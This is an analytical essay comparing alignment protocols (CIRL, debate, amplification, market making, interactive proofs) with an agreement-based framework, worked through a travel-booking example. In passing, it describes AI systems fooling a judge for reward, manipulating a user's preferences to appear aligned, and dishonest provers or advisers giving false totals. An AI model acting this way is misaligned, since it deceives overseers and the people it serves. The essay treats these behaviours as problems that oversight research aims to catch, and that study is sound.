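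The third result is more practical because it requires neither long conversations nor substitutes. But the user must measure how well each model serves her before she chooses, which is hard when she cannot judge the quality of the models' advice.

Collina and colleagues also tested whether a weighted average of misaligned models can come close to a person's values. A language model scored 1,000 moral scenarios under one prompt, which stood for the human, and under 100 variations of it, which stood for the AI systems. The best weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single variation. On film ratings, where real viewers supplied the human scores, the reduction was about 71%. The weights mattered there, because a simple average did worse than the best single variation.

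These experiments measured average error, but the theorems depend on the largest error over all actions and states, which may be much larger. Also, no weighting can remove a bias that all the providers share. For example, if every model favours drugs over exercise because drug companies sponsor them all, every weighted average of the models will also favour drugs.

Competition works here much as it does in debate, where a rival can gain by exposing a falsehood that two debaters would otherwise both assert. But debaters want the judge to choose them, whereas these providers care about what the user does, whichever model she listens to. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the theory from one user to many and distinguishes providers that can adapt their models to each user from those that must offer everyone the same one. Under a stronger condition on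 the providers' aims, and some further assumptions, competition serves all the users well even if each provider offers only one model.

### Is matching the human the right goal?

An AI system that agrees with a person who is wrong will be wrong too. Nayebi holds that safety is relative to what the human already prefers, so the AI should aim to match the human. The criterion in Nayebi's paper fits this view because it compares the agents' expectations only with each other, not with the truth.

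On questions of preference, an assistant is often right to match the human. If f is how much the traveller would enjoy surfing, she usually knows better than her assistant. She can still be mistaken, for instance if she has never tried it, but the assistant would need a good reason to overrule her.

The agreement criterion does not fully capture even this goal, because it does not depend on who changed their mind. An assistant that learns she prefers calm water and one that talks her into surfing both end up agreeing with her, but only the first matches what she already preferred. Honest agents with a fixed f would not manipulate each other like this. A real system trained to reduce the gap between its expectations and a person's could do so by changing the person's, unless its designers measured her preferences beforehand or kept them fixed during training.

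A relative definition of safety also depends on whose preferences count. An assistant that helps a user poison a neighbour matches the user's preferences perfectly. The framework can include the neighbour as another agent, but someone has to decide to include him.

Matching is a poor goal for questions of fact. Suppose the traveller thinks her passport has a 0.9 chance of arriving in time, but her assistant has seen news of a strike at the passport office and puts the chance at 0.1. If the assistant's only goal were to match her, it could say 0.9, and she would book the trip to Bali. An honest assistant would say 0.1 and explain why, and they might then agree on a low number. She would be better off because the assistant told her what it knew, with the agreement a by-product.

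A defender of the relative definition could reply that people generally want their assistants to be right about facts, so an assistant that goes along with the traveller's false belief does not match her preferences. This is reasonable, but the assistant must now match what she would expect if she knew everything the assistant knows, which is the pooled expectation. A small gap between their current expectations therefore no longer shows that the assistant has succeeded.

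Many requests involve both kinds of question. When the assistant helps the traveller choose a beach, it should defer to her about whether she wants surf, and she should defer to it about the state of the sea. One sentence from each would be enough to make the choice, but their expectations already match before either speaks, so the agreement criterion doesn't require them to say anything.

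## Other common formalisms: complexity classes, interactive proofs and games with a verifier

Researchers have also compared alignment protocols on grounds other than agreement. Some rank protocols by the hardest questions they can answer. Others study how a weak verifier can question a powerful prover, or count the mistakes that AI systems make while they learn from a judge. These approaches all define success by whether an answer is correct, so they describe debate more faithfully than the agreement framework does. They describe CIRL less well, because the unknown in CIRL is what the person wants.

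### Why amplification reaches PSPACE

Suppose two players take turns choosing between two moves, and the game ends after 20 moves. A person wants to know whether the first player can force a win. She can ask two copies of the model, one about each position the next move could lead to. If it is the first player's turn, she answers "yes" when either copy does. If it is the second player's turn, she answers "yes" only when both do. The copies use the same method, and after 20 levels the game is over and anyone can see who won.

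The tree has about a million final positions, but nobody has to look at more than two subanswers at a time. Any question in PSPACE can be rewritten as a game of this kind with polynomially many moves, which is also why debate reaches PSPACE. Amplification can therefore answer all of these questions if every copy splits its question correctly. It cannot go beyond PSPACE while the number of levels stays polynomial, because a computer could work through the tree one branch at a time, storing only the current branch.

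Irving and colleagues also compare the parts of amplification and debate. They describe amplification as having an answerer, a questioner that splits questions and a checker that combines the subanswers. The answerer resembles a debater and the checker resembles the judge. The questioner takes the place of the second debater, but it learns by imitating a person's subquestions, whereas a debater learns by trying to win.

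This affects how many steps the protocols need. If a person can only compare two holiday destinations at a time, a debate about 1,024 destinations takes two statements, because the second debater can name a better destination if there is one. Amplification needs ten levels of comparisons, each halving the number of candidates. Irving and colleagues point out that debate's advantage disappears if the questioner learns to expose the answerer's inconsistencies, which would make amplification more like debate.

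### Hubinger's classification

Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, extends the comparison to other protocols. He makes three assumptions:

- The person can solve any problem in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, but nothing harder.
- Training produces optimal models, however much computation they would need.
- The person can consult the models during training, and each consultation takes her only one step.

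A protocol *accesses* a class if, for every problem in the class, the person has a strategy under which any optimal model answers correctly. She does not need to be able to check the answer herself. If she accepted only answers she could check, debate would access NP instead of PSPACE.

The table lists the classes from Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), in order of increasing size. Each class is a lower bound, so a protocol may do more than its row indicates.

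| Class | Problems it contains | Protocols |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Imitating the person directly |
| PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
| NEXP | Solutions can be checked in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Solvable by a program that always finishes | Amplification with pointers, market making with pointers |

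In recursive reward modelling, models help a person evaluate the behaviour of another model, which learns from her evaluations. Market making uses one model to predict what a person will conclude and another to supply arguments that change the prediction. Cross-examination lets debaters question earlier versions of their opponent. Pointers are short references to texts of any length, and they let a person work with texts too long for her to read in full.

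Hubinger first placed amplification in PSPACE, then raised the class to EXP within a week. In the meantime, a commenter had posted a similar proof. Suppose a person wants to know what one memory cell contains after the last step of a computation that runs for 2³⁰⁰ steps and fills an enormous memory. The answer depends on a few facts about the step before, so she asks copies of the model for those facts, and each copy does the same for its own question. The questions stay short because even a step number as large as 2³⁰⁰ has only 91 digits.

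However, the chain of questions is 2³⁰⁰ levels deep. Irving and colleagues' comparison allows only polynomially many levels, so the two results are compatible. Training could never build up 2³⁰⁰ levels one at a time, so PSPACE is the more informative class for amplification in practice, though it is still far too optimistic.

Commenters raised several objections to the classification. One argued that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, so real training will never produce the optimal models that the proofs describe. If the arguments for a protocol's safety also assume optimal models, they do not show that real models are safe. Hubinger agreed that such arguments may not apply to real models, but took this as a reason to look for guarantees that hold for models that are not optimal. Doubly-efficient debate and prover-estimator debate later provided some of these guarantees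 by limiting how much computation the honest debater needs.

Another objection is that complexity classes describe how a problem's difficulty grows with its size, while people have fixed limits. A person can solve a small case of a logic puzzle that is hard in general, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, even though multiplication is in P. A commenter found most of the proofs less convincing than the original one for debate, because in those proofs a person simulates a computer one step at a time. Nobody expects that to happen in practice, whereas real debates are supposed to work by narrowing a disagreement.

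A commenter gave the most reasonable defence, comparing the results to proofs that a learning algorithm would succeed with unlimited data and computation. Such a proof does not show that the algorithm works in practice, but the lack of one would be a reason for concern.

### What protocols in the same class need not share

A theorem in complexity theory shows that a single prover can convince a verifier of any true statement in PSPACE, as long as the verifier can ask random questions. Debate's second debater is therefore unnecessary if complexity class is the only consideration. But the proof requires rewriting every step of a computation as arithmetic, which is impossible if some steps are human judgements. Debate avoids this requirement because the debaters can narrow their dispute to one judgement and ask a person to decide it.

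Protocols in the same class can also handle errors differently. In amplification, a wrong subanswer can pass unnoticed from one level to the next, whereas in debate the opposing debater has a reason to expose it.

CIRL does not fit the classification. A complexity class contains questions whose answers depend only on the question, but whether a robot should make paperclips depends on θ, the parameter that represents what the person wants. Including θ in the question would turn CIRL into an ordinary planning problem and give the robot the information it has to learn. θ could instead be part of the person's strategy, since the models train on her answers. An optimal model would then already have learned θ, and the classification does not measure how many answers that took or how much reward the person gave up by teaching.

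### Market making

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the protocol for a yes-or-no question as follows:

1. A predictor estimates the probability that the person will say "yes" at the end.
2. An adversary gives the argument that it expects to change this estimate the most.
3. The predictor makes a new estimate, and the two repeat these steps until the estimates stop changing.
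4. The person reads the arguments and gives her own probability, which becomes the target for all of the predictor's estimates.

After training, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the adversary. Suppose the predictor starts with a probability of 0.9 that the traveller will choose Bali. The adversary points out that her passport may not arrive in time, and the estimate falls to 0.2. It then mentions an express passport service, and the estimate rises to 0.8. If no further argument changes it, a well-trained predictor should output 0.8 from the start.

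The name comes from prediction markets. A trader who can influence an event before betting on it profits most by moving its probability far from the current price. A stable price suggests that the trader cannot move the probability much.

Of all these protocols, market making has the success condition closest to agreement, because the predictor has to match what the person would think after hearing every relevant argument, even if she thinks something different now. An assistant that knew about a strike at the passport office would do badly by repeating the traveller's optimistic estimate, since the adversary could mention the strike. Market making works only if true arguments persuade her more than false ones, and Hubinger acknowledges that they may not.

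The adversary must also be *myopic*, meaning it optimizes only the effect of its next argument. Otherwise it could gain by releasing information in a misleading order. For example, moving an estimate directly from 0.5 to 0.9 changes it by 0.4, but moving it first to 0.1 and then to 0.9 changes it by a total of 1.2.

A commenter on Hubinger's post disputed his ranking, arguing that market making belongs with NP, below debate. If a person can add only two numbers at a time, a debate about the sum of 1,000 numbers takes about ten halvings, whereas in market making the person would have to see nearly all the numbers. Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own answers. For example, it could report that the predictor gives 143 for the first half of the list and 155 for the second, and the person would only have to check that these add up to 298. If the predictor is right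 about shorter lists, the adversary can expose any wrong total for a longer one.

This requires the person to trust answers she cannot check. The commenter pointed out that a predictor could use "2 + 5 = 8" to support "8 − 5 = 2" and then use the second to support the first, the same circularity that can affect amplification. Another commenter thought that debate could also reach R if the judge could assume that the debaters answer all smaller questions correctly. Market making therefore seems to rank above debate because its proof allows the person to trust the model's other answers, not because of anything specific to markets.

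*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to language models, which trade on a statement while presenting evidence and reasoning. The price is supposed to settle at the models' collective belief about the truth, whereas Hubinger's predictor estimates what a person will conclude. When the price is stable, no trader expects to profit by changing it, but the traders may not have shared everything they know, as in the previous section's example of two random bits.

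### A hybrid of amplification and debate

If two protocols are close enough to share a framework, it should also be possible to combine them. *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (Hubinger, 2020) does this by holding debates between copies of the amplified human, the person who answers with the model's help. The amplified human provides each argument, decides whether the debate should continue and judges which side was more helpful. The model then learns from three signals:

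- a reward for winning the debate and a penalty for losing it
- a penalty for differing from the amplified human's answers
- a penalty for behaviour that the amplified human considers potentially catastrophic

The first signal comes from debate and the second from amplification. A designer can move between the two protocols by changing the weights on these signals during training. Changing the length of the debates has a similar effect, because a debate that always ends after one argument is just amplification. The combination could be useful because amplification trains on a sample of subquestions and may miss the one that contains an error, while a debater has a reason to go straight to it.

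A commenter objected that the person in the middle does not behave as if she were in a zero-sum game, which can change the equilibrium. Suppose a model advises someone playing rock-paper-scissors, and she dislikes paper so much that she plays rock instead a third of the time when the model recommends it. The best strategy is to play each move a third of the time, so the model has to recommend paper half the time, scissors a third of the time and rock a sixth of the time.

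In this example, debate's reward for winning favours those unequal recommendations, but amplification's penalty for differing from the amplified human favours recommending what she actually plays. If the model copies her moves, it recommends paper a third of the time, and she plays it only two ninths of the time. Each further round of copying reduces how often she plays paper by another third. The only recommendations she would follow exactly contain no paper, and an opponent who always plays rock can then never lose.

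Hubinger replied that he mainly wants the process to end up as amplification, and that he expects the model and the amplified human to become nearly identical, which would restore the debate equilibrium. The example shows that the second point does not follow if the person changes the model's advice in a consistent direction. His reply is more plausible when the person understands the arguments well enough to pass them on faithfully.

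### Interactive proofs and prover-verifier games

In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a statement is true. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement with high probability. *Soundness* means that no prover, however dishonest, can convince the verifier of a false statement except with a small probability, called the soundness error. These definitions suit debate because they allow for lying, which Nayebi's framework excludes by assumption.

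For example, a prover might claim that one large table of numbers, C, is the matrix product of two others, A and B. The verifier can choose a random list of zeros and ones, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with the list multiplied by C. This takes much less work than multiplying A by B. A false claim passes this check at most half the time, so it passes ten independent checks less than once in 1,000 attempts.

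Interactive proofs can go beyond NP only if the verifier has a small chance of accepting a false statement. Without that chance, any conversation that ended in acceptance would itself be a proof. The prover could send the whole conversation in one message for the verifier to check, as in NP.

A prover-verifier game turns these definitions into a training method by giving both sides rewards to learn from. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) restate an earlier result by Anil and colleagues that connects the game's equilibria to error-free proof protocols. They also examine the case where the verifier may make some errors. In one of their constructions, a sound and complete protocol exists, but one question affects the players' average loss so much that the verifier prioritizes getting it right. To do so, the verifier mixes strategies in a way that draws the prover away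 from the valid protocol.

Soundness applies to each false statement separately, but training usually minimises an average. That average can be low even if the verifier always accepts a rare kind of false statement, just as agreement with probability 1 − δ can leave a rare kind of question unconstrained. A dishonest prover could learn to use such statements.

In most of this work, the verifier is an algorithm that performs every check correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* makes the verifier a person who can make mistakes. She asks a language model for details that support its claim and checks them one at a time. She rejects the claim if a check fails, and accepts it once enough checks have passed. A review is *(δ, γ)-certified* if she accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and accepts a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ.

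More checks reduce δ but increase γ, since each check may mistakenly reject a true claim. Suppose a person checks a matrix product by the method above, the model always responds adequately, and she makes a mistake in 1% of the checks. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most 0.51.

| Number of checks | Largest chance of accepting a false claim | Smallest chance of accepting a true claim |
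|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.8% | 96.1% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 95.1% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 94.1% |

Five is the only number of checks that keeps both kinds of error below 5%. If the rate of mistakes were somewhat higher, no number of checks would keep both below that level.

The guarantee also depends on the task providing checks that a false claim is likely to fail. In another of the paper's examples, an organiser checks a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and violates only one, she would need about 300 random checks to find the violation with 95% probability, so checking all 100 in order would be quicker. Random checks save work when an error affects many of the requirements she might check. Li and colleagues' sensitivity ρ expresses the same condition for debate.

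The paper's experiments used a second language model in place of the person, on two sets of difficult exam questions. Answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others. The verifier rejected most of the wrong answers that the prover was told to defend. The experiments did not measure how reliably people would perform the checks.

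Amplification is harder to describe as an interactive proof because the person builds her answer from the model's subanswers. She normally accepts these without checking them, so the basic protocol has no soundness guarantee against a model that lies. CIRL fits even less well. An interactive proof helps a verifier who cannot tell whether a claim is true, but in CIRL the person already knows θ and the robot needs to learn it. She could check a robot's claim that making 50 paperclips and 50 staples would suit her best, but this would not help the robot find the right plan. The paper also fixes the truth of every statement before the review begins, so it could not represent a person who is still working out what she wants.

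### Certifying an answer and learning to give it

A proof that the honest debater can win does not show that a model will learn how to win. Lechner and colleagues argue that research on debate has focused on checking answers and largely ignored how models learn to produce them. They also doubt that AI systems will ever solve the hardest problems in PSPACE, for much the same reason as Hubinger's commenter. They expect AI to surpass people mainly by learning facts about the world that people don't know.

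In their model, introduced in the first section, the debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face. Each judge is a rule that turns a question and a debate into a verdict, and each rule implies one correct answer to every question. In each round, one debater (the Proposer) gives and defends an answer, and the other (the Responder) tries to refute it.

Lechner and colleagues define a *debate learning dimension* for debaters who cooperate. It comes from a tree that contains every answer and argument the debaters could choose, along with the verdicts and next questions that would be worst for them. Because the debaters never see the correct answers, the score for each path through the tree is the number of wrong answers they would have proposed under the least favourable judge consistent with all the verdicts. The main theorem is that the dimension equals the lowest limit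 on mistakes that deterministic debaters can guarantee. If the dimension is infinite, they cannot guarantee any fixed limit, even though each individual answer could be certified in a debate.

A small example shows how debaters can fail to learn. The Proposer answers a yes-or-no question whose correct answer is unknown, and can defend its answer with argument 0 or argument 1. One argument leads the judge to the correct answer whatever the Responder says. With the other, the judge repeats what the Responder says. Neither debater knows which argument is which.

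Suppose the Proposer keeps its choice until it loses, and the Responder always repeats the Proposer's answer. With probability 1/4, the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument. It then wins every round, so it keeps the wrong answer forever. The Responder's behaviour is still optimal under the usual worst-case objective, because a Proposer with the right answer and the good argument would beat any Responder.

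Lechner and colleagues therefore propose judging debaters by their *regret*, which for the Responder means counting only the rounds it could have won. A Responder with no regret always contradicts the Proposer, and the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5. This is a fair criticism of the worst-case objective but a weaker one of debate itself, because contradicting the Proposer never does worse than repeating its answer and sometimes does better. A Responder trained to win would probably learn to contradict.

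In this example, cooperating debaters would know the answer within three rounds, because they could try both replies to one argument and then, if necessary, the other argument. Lechner and colleagues claim that cooperation also has a large advantage over competition when the competitors minimise regret. The example they give for this does not seem to support it. Every question but one has the answer "no" under all the possible judges, so the Proposer knows those answers. It may still lose half of its debates, because it must guess which argument will convince the judge. But it has no reason to propose "yes", which the Responder can always refute. It would therefore lose many debates while making at most one mistake.

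Competition matters most when debaters might prefer to fool the judge, a possibility that the cooperative model leaves out. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that models trained by reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model acts as the judge, learned to fool the judge into giving them undeservedly high rewards. Adding a debate opponent reduced this.

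Even when the debaters cooperate, a few errors by the judge can lead to many mistakes. If the dimension is d and the judge is wrong in at most k rounds, a randomised strategy makes at most 16kd mistakes on average, or 480 for d = 3 and k = 10. The lower bound described earlier is also proportional to kd, so a better strategy could reduce the factor of 16 but could not remove the dependence on d for every problem.

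This model is closer to CIRL than complexity classes or interactive proofs are, because the debaters have to learn what the judge is like. If the questions are about whether she wants a given action, each possible θ corresponds to a different judge, and the debaters infer θ from her verdicts much as a robot infers it from her actions. But the judge follows a fixed rule, so she can't choose a verdict to teach the debaters about θ, as the person in the office-supplies game teaches the robot by making one paperclip and one staple. All mistakes also count equally in this model, whereas in CIRL a mistake matters only as much as the reward she loses by it.

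## The three protocols compared on one task and on their assumptions

A client asks an AI assistant to choose between two plans for 100 trips over the coming year, one comfortable and one cheap. The assistant does not know whether comfort is worth €10 or €40 a trip to her (€1,000 or €4,000 over the year), and it considers the two equally likely.

The client does not know how much more the comfortable plan costs. To find out, she would have to add up 1,024 price differences, one for each fare, fee and discount. At a minute each, this would take about 17 hours, more time than she has. She thinks the total is equally likely to be €3,000 or €6,000.

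Comfort is worth €4,000 to the client and costs €3,000, so the comfortable plan would leave her €1,000 better off. Neither she nor the assistant can tell this alone. She knows what comfort is worth to her but expects it to cost €4,500 on average. The assistant can work out the cost but expects comfort to be worth €2,500 to her on average. Each would therefore choose the cheap plan.

### Which way the missing information travels

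In CIRL, the assistant learns the client's taste from her choices. Suppose she first books a separate trip herself and pays €25 more for the comfortable seat. She would not do this if comfort were worth only €10 to her, so the assistant learns that it is worth €40. The assistant already knows what the plans cost, so it books the comfortable one.

If that seat cost €50 more, a client who ignored the assistant would refuse it whatever her taste. In CIRL, she may take it and lose €10, because teaching the assistant has a 50% chance of gaining her €1,000.

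CIRL doesn't address the client's difficulty in adding up the prices. Both players can see the prices, which are part of the world state, and the definition doesn't account for the time needed to add them. The assistant receives the client's own reward, so it has no reason to misuse the total. But if a real assistant adds the prices wrongly, or earns a commission on the cheap plan, the client has no way to notice.

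In debate, the client learns the cost from two assistants who disagree about it. One says that the comfortable plan costs €6,000 more, and the other says €3,000. They halve the list ten times, until only one disputed price difference is left, which she can check in a minute. Once she knows the cost, she weighs it against her own taste and picks the comfortable plan.

The debaters never learn her taste, so they should debate what the plan costs, not which plan she should choose. An honest debater could not know the right choice unless she stated her taste at the start.

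With amplification, she also learns the cost. She asks one copy of the model for the total of the first 512 price differences and another for the total of the rest, then adds the two. Each copy splits its half the same way. Some information also passes from people to the model, which learns from their answers in training how they weigh comfort against price. But a model trained by many people will learn a typical taste, which this client may not share.

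With only two plans, communication in either direction is enough, because only one party needs to know both facts to choose. In CIRL, an assistant that wants what the client wants makes the choice, while in debate the client makes it and need not trust either assistant.

If there are a million possible itineraries, the assistant cannot tell her the cost of each one, so it has to know her taste to search for a good one. She may still want to check its proposal. A second assistant could win a debate by naming an itinerary that is better for someone who would pay €40 a trip for comfort.

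### What the agreement framework makes of each gap

To treat the task as an agreement problem, let the objective be the amount by which the comfortable plan leaves the client better off. Before they speak, she and the assistant have the same mistaken expectation, that the plan will leave her €500 worse off.

This does not yet count as agreement if δ is small. There are four equally likely combinations of taste and cost, and in two of them the client's and the assistant's expectations would differ by €3,000, so they have to talk. The client announces that she expects a loss of €500. She would have announced a loss of €3,500 if comfort were worth only €1,000 to her, so the assistant learns her taste and now expects a gain of €1,000. It announces this, and from this second message she learns the cost.

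This is a reasonable account of the first gap. The client has no motive to mislead the assistant about her taste, although she may find it hard to quantify. Nayebi assumes that every agent, including each person, can evaluate the objective in any state. He compares this assumption to CIRL, reasoning that people can often tell whether a task has turned out well without specifying each step. The client can judge comfort this way, since she may need only one trip to know whether the better seat was worth €40.

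The client cannot tell whether a total of 1,024 prices is correct by looking at it. This is hard to translate, because an ideal Bayesian would add up the prices at once and the second gap would not exist. To preserve the gap, the translation has to hide the prices from the client and treat their total as a fact that only the assistant has observed. One honest announcement then supplies the total, while the debaters exchange about 20 messages to establish it. Debate therefore looks wasteful by message count, but it uses the extra messages because the client has no guarantee that an announcement is honest.

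The version for agents with limited computing power does not remove the difficulty. If each state lists all the prices, the client needs 17 hours to evaluate the objective in one state. For ε = 0.1, the sampling procedure needs at least 400 samples for one estimate, which would take her 284 days of nonstop addition. If each state lists only the total, she can evaluate it in moments, but someone must already have added up the prices. The framework can weight people's time more heavily than an AI system's, but it has no equivalent of an opponent who points the client to the one price worth checking.

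### Ten properties of four frameworks

In the AAAI paper, Nayebi supports his claim to generalise earlier approaches with a table of ten properties, all of which his framework has. Below are his entries for the three protocols and for the "tractable agreement" of Collina and colleagues, in which a doctor and a model exchange calibrated predictions.

| Property | CIRL | Amplification | Debate | Tractable agreement |
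|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs no common prior | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Allows approximate agreement | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Supports several objectives | no | no | no | no |
| Supports many agents | no | no | no | yes |
| Handles rich histories | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Works for agents with limited computing power | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tolerates unequal costs of evaluation or interaction | no | no | no | no |
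| Is robust to noisy messages or judgements | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Provides upper bounds | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Proves lower bounds | no | no | no | no |

According to these entries, amplification and debate differ only in whether they allow approximate agreement, and that difference disappears for prover-estimator debate. The earlier sections on the individual protocols give reasons to doubt some of the other entries, such as the one on CIRL's use of history.

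Doubly-efficient debate allows the parties to do unequal amounts of work, although the full table wrongly credits only Nayebi's framework with this. It limits the judge's work separately from the debaters'. In the travel task, the debaters may have to total all 1,024 prices, while the client checks one. Amplification also treats the person's time as scarce.

In the table, Nayebi's framework is also the only one that supports several objectives, but CIRL's single reward can combine comfort and price, weighted by the client's taste. Treating comfort and cost as two separate objectives would not be enough in the agreement framework, because the client and the assistant could agree exactly on each plan's comfort and cost without the assistant knowing which plan she prefers. They would need a third objective for a plan's overall value, which CIRL's reward already measures. The entry for tractable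 agreement is doubtful too, because in one version of that protocol the parties recommend actions, and any number of figures can describe the outcome.

The entry on noise for debate appears to conflict with the paper's introduction, where Nayebi writes that debate relies critically on "a correct and unbiased human judge". Both can be true if they concern different kinds of error. If the client sometimes misreads a price at random, she can read it several times and go by the majority. But if the booking site leaves out a tax, she will get the same wrong price every time.

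One version of doubly-efficient debate averages repeated human answers in this way, so "yes" is fair for that version. The original debate theorem assumes that the judge does the final check correctly. A single entry for all the debate papers would hide this difference.

The "Yes" for amplification is more generous, because small errors can accumulate from level to level unless people add checks or repeat questions. The entry for CIRL is fair if the robot has a good model of the person's mistakes.

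All four frameworks also have a "yes" for limited computing power, but their assumptions about it are very different. The original debate theorem limits only the judge, doubly-efficient debate also limits the honest debater, and CIRL's definition limits neither player.

The "no" for lower bounds may be fair for the debate papers in the row, the latest of which is from 2025, but Li and colleagues have since proved a lower bound on the number of human judgements that debates with sensitive arguments need.

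Correcting these entries would make the table a better comparison of assumptions, but it would not show that one framework contains another. None of the ten properties concerns what each party is rewarded for. Nayebi writes that his framework generalises earlier approaches "by relaxing their strong assumptions", but relaxing an assumption generalises a theorem only if the conclusion still holds without it. The conclusion of a debate theorem is that the honest side can win, and this cannot be stated in a framework that has no winner.

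### The protocols against the five questions

The five questions from the first section cover rewards and treat the rules of communication separately from its cost. The last column of the table below shows what remains of each protocol when it is treated as an agreement problem, with the repairs from earlier sections.

| Question | CIRL | Debate | Amplification | What the agreement translation keeps |
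|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part, and what do they know? | A person who knows her reward, and a robot that does not | Two AI systems, and a judge who cannot work out the answer alone | A person, and copies of a model that can answer easier questions | Differences in information, but for ideal agents no differences in computing ability |
| Which messages may they send, and at what cost? | Actions, which may cost reward | Short statements, with few human judgements | Subquestions and answers, with little of the person's time | An exchange of messages, and separate time costs for people and AI systems, but not the limits on what they may send |
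| What counts as success? | The highest expected reward by the person's standard | A correct verdict | A model that approximates a huge team of copies of the person | Close expectations, which can ensure a good choice in CIRL and a good imitation in one round of amplification, but not a correct verdict in debate |
| What is each party's reward for? | Both receive the person's reward | Each debater is rewarded for winning | The model is rewarded for matching the amplified human | Nothing, because the framework assumes honest reports |
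| Which theorems apply? | The game reduces to a planning problem for one actor | An honest debater can win, under conditions that vary by protocol | Ideal copies can solve any problem in PSPACE | None of these. Nayebi's upper bounds require agents to exchange expectations, and his lower bounds apply only if the task is hard enough and success requires agreement |

The row on rewards matters most for debate. In the travel task, an assistant that earns a commission on the cheap plan would report a false total of €6,000 if it could do so undetected, and the reward for winning gives its opponent a reason to expose it.

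### Four shared abstractions

Nayebi also argues for treating the protocols together, proposing that earlier approaches implicitly rely on iterative reasoning, mutual updating, common knowledge and "convergence under shared frameworks". In an October 2025 talk, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), he presents these as four abstractions that underlie debate and CIRL. He asks whether anything can be proved about such interactions in general without always assuming exact alignment or a common prior.

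The talk leaves amplification out of this comparison, although a summary page, *⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement* (Nayebi, 2025), claims that the framework covers all three protocols. Neither the talk nor the AAAI paper defines the four terms separately, so the test below uses their ordinary meanings.

*Iterative reasoning* loosely fits all three protocols. Debaters narrow a dispute step by step, and amplification builds each model with the help of the previous one. A CIRL game can end after one move by each player, as in the travel task, but each player still has to think about how the other thinks. For example, a client who takes the €50 seat relies on the assistant to work out why.

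*Mutual updating* fits the three protocols poorly. In CIRL, only the assistant learns about the reward. In the travel debate, both debaters knew the cost from the start and only the client changed her mind; the losing debater may keep insisting on €6,000. In amplification, both sides change, but updating in the agreement theorems means pooling evidence about a fixed fact, and the two sides are not doing that.

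CIRL assumes the most *common knowledge*. Both players know the rules and the probability of each possible taste, and both see every action, so in the optimal solution the client can work out what the assistant believes. In debate, the transcript is public, but the debaters may not know how the judge decides, as in the model by Lechner and colleagues. Amplification requires much less common knowledge. For example, a copy that adds up 512 prices need not know that they are part of a travel plan.

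The agreement framework needs far more common knowledge than any of this, because each listener has to know what the speaker would have announced in every other state. The assistant could infer the client's taste from her announcement of a €500 loss only because it knew how she had arrived at that figure. Otherwise, it could not have separated her taste from her guess about the cost.

The term *convergence* fits amplification best, because training rewards the model for matching the amplified human. The CIRL assistant only has to choose the right plan, and its estimate of how much the client values comfort may remain far off. A debate ends with a verdict, but the two debaters may still disagree as much as they did at the start.

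The four abstractions are also too broad to pick out alignment protocols. Suppose the client haggles with a travel agent over the price of the comfortable plan. They take turns making offers, revise them after hearing each other's, both know every offer, and end at the same price. This haggling fits all four abstractions, yet the agent may have lied about his costs throughout.

In the October 2025 talk, Nayebi describes his ideal agents as rational, unbounded and capable, which a dishonest travel agent could also be. In a June 2026 talk, he instead calls them "cooperative", an assumption that would exclude the dishonest agent. CIRL makes the same assumption by giving both players one reward. In a debate, however, the assistants have opposed rewards, and the client relies on that opposition to learn the true cost.
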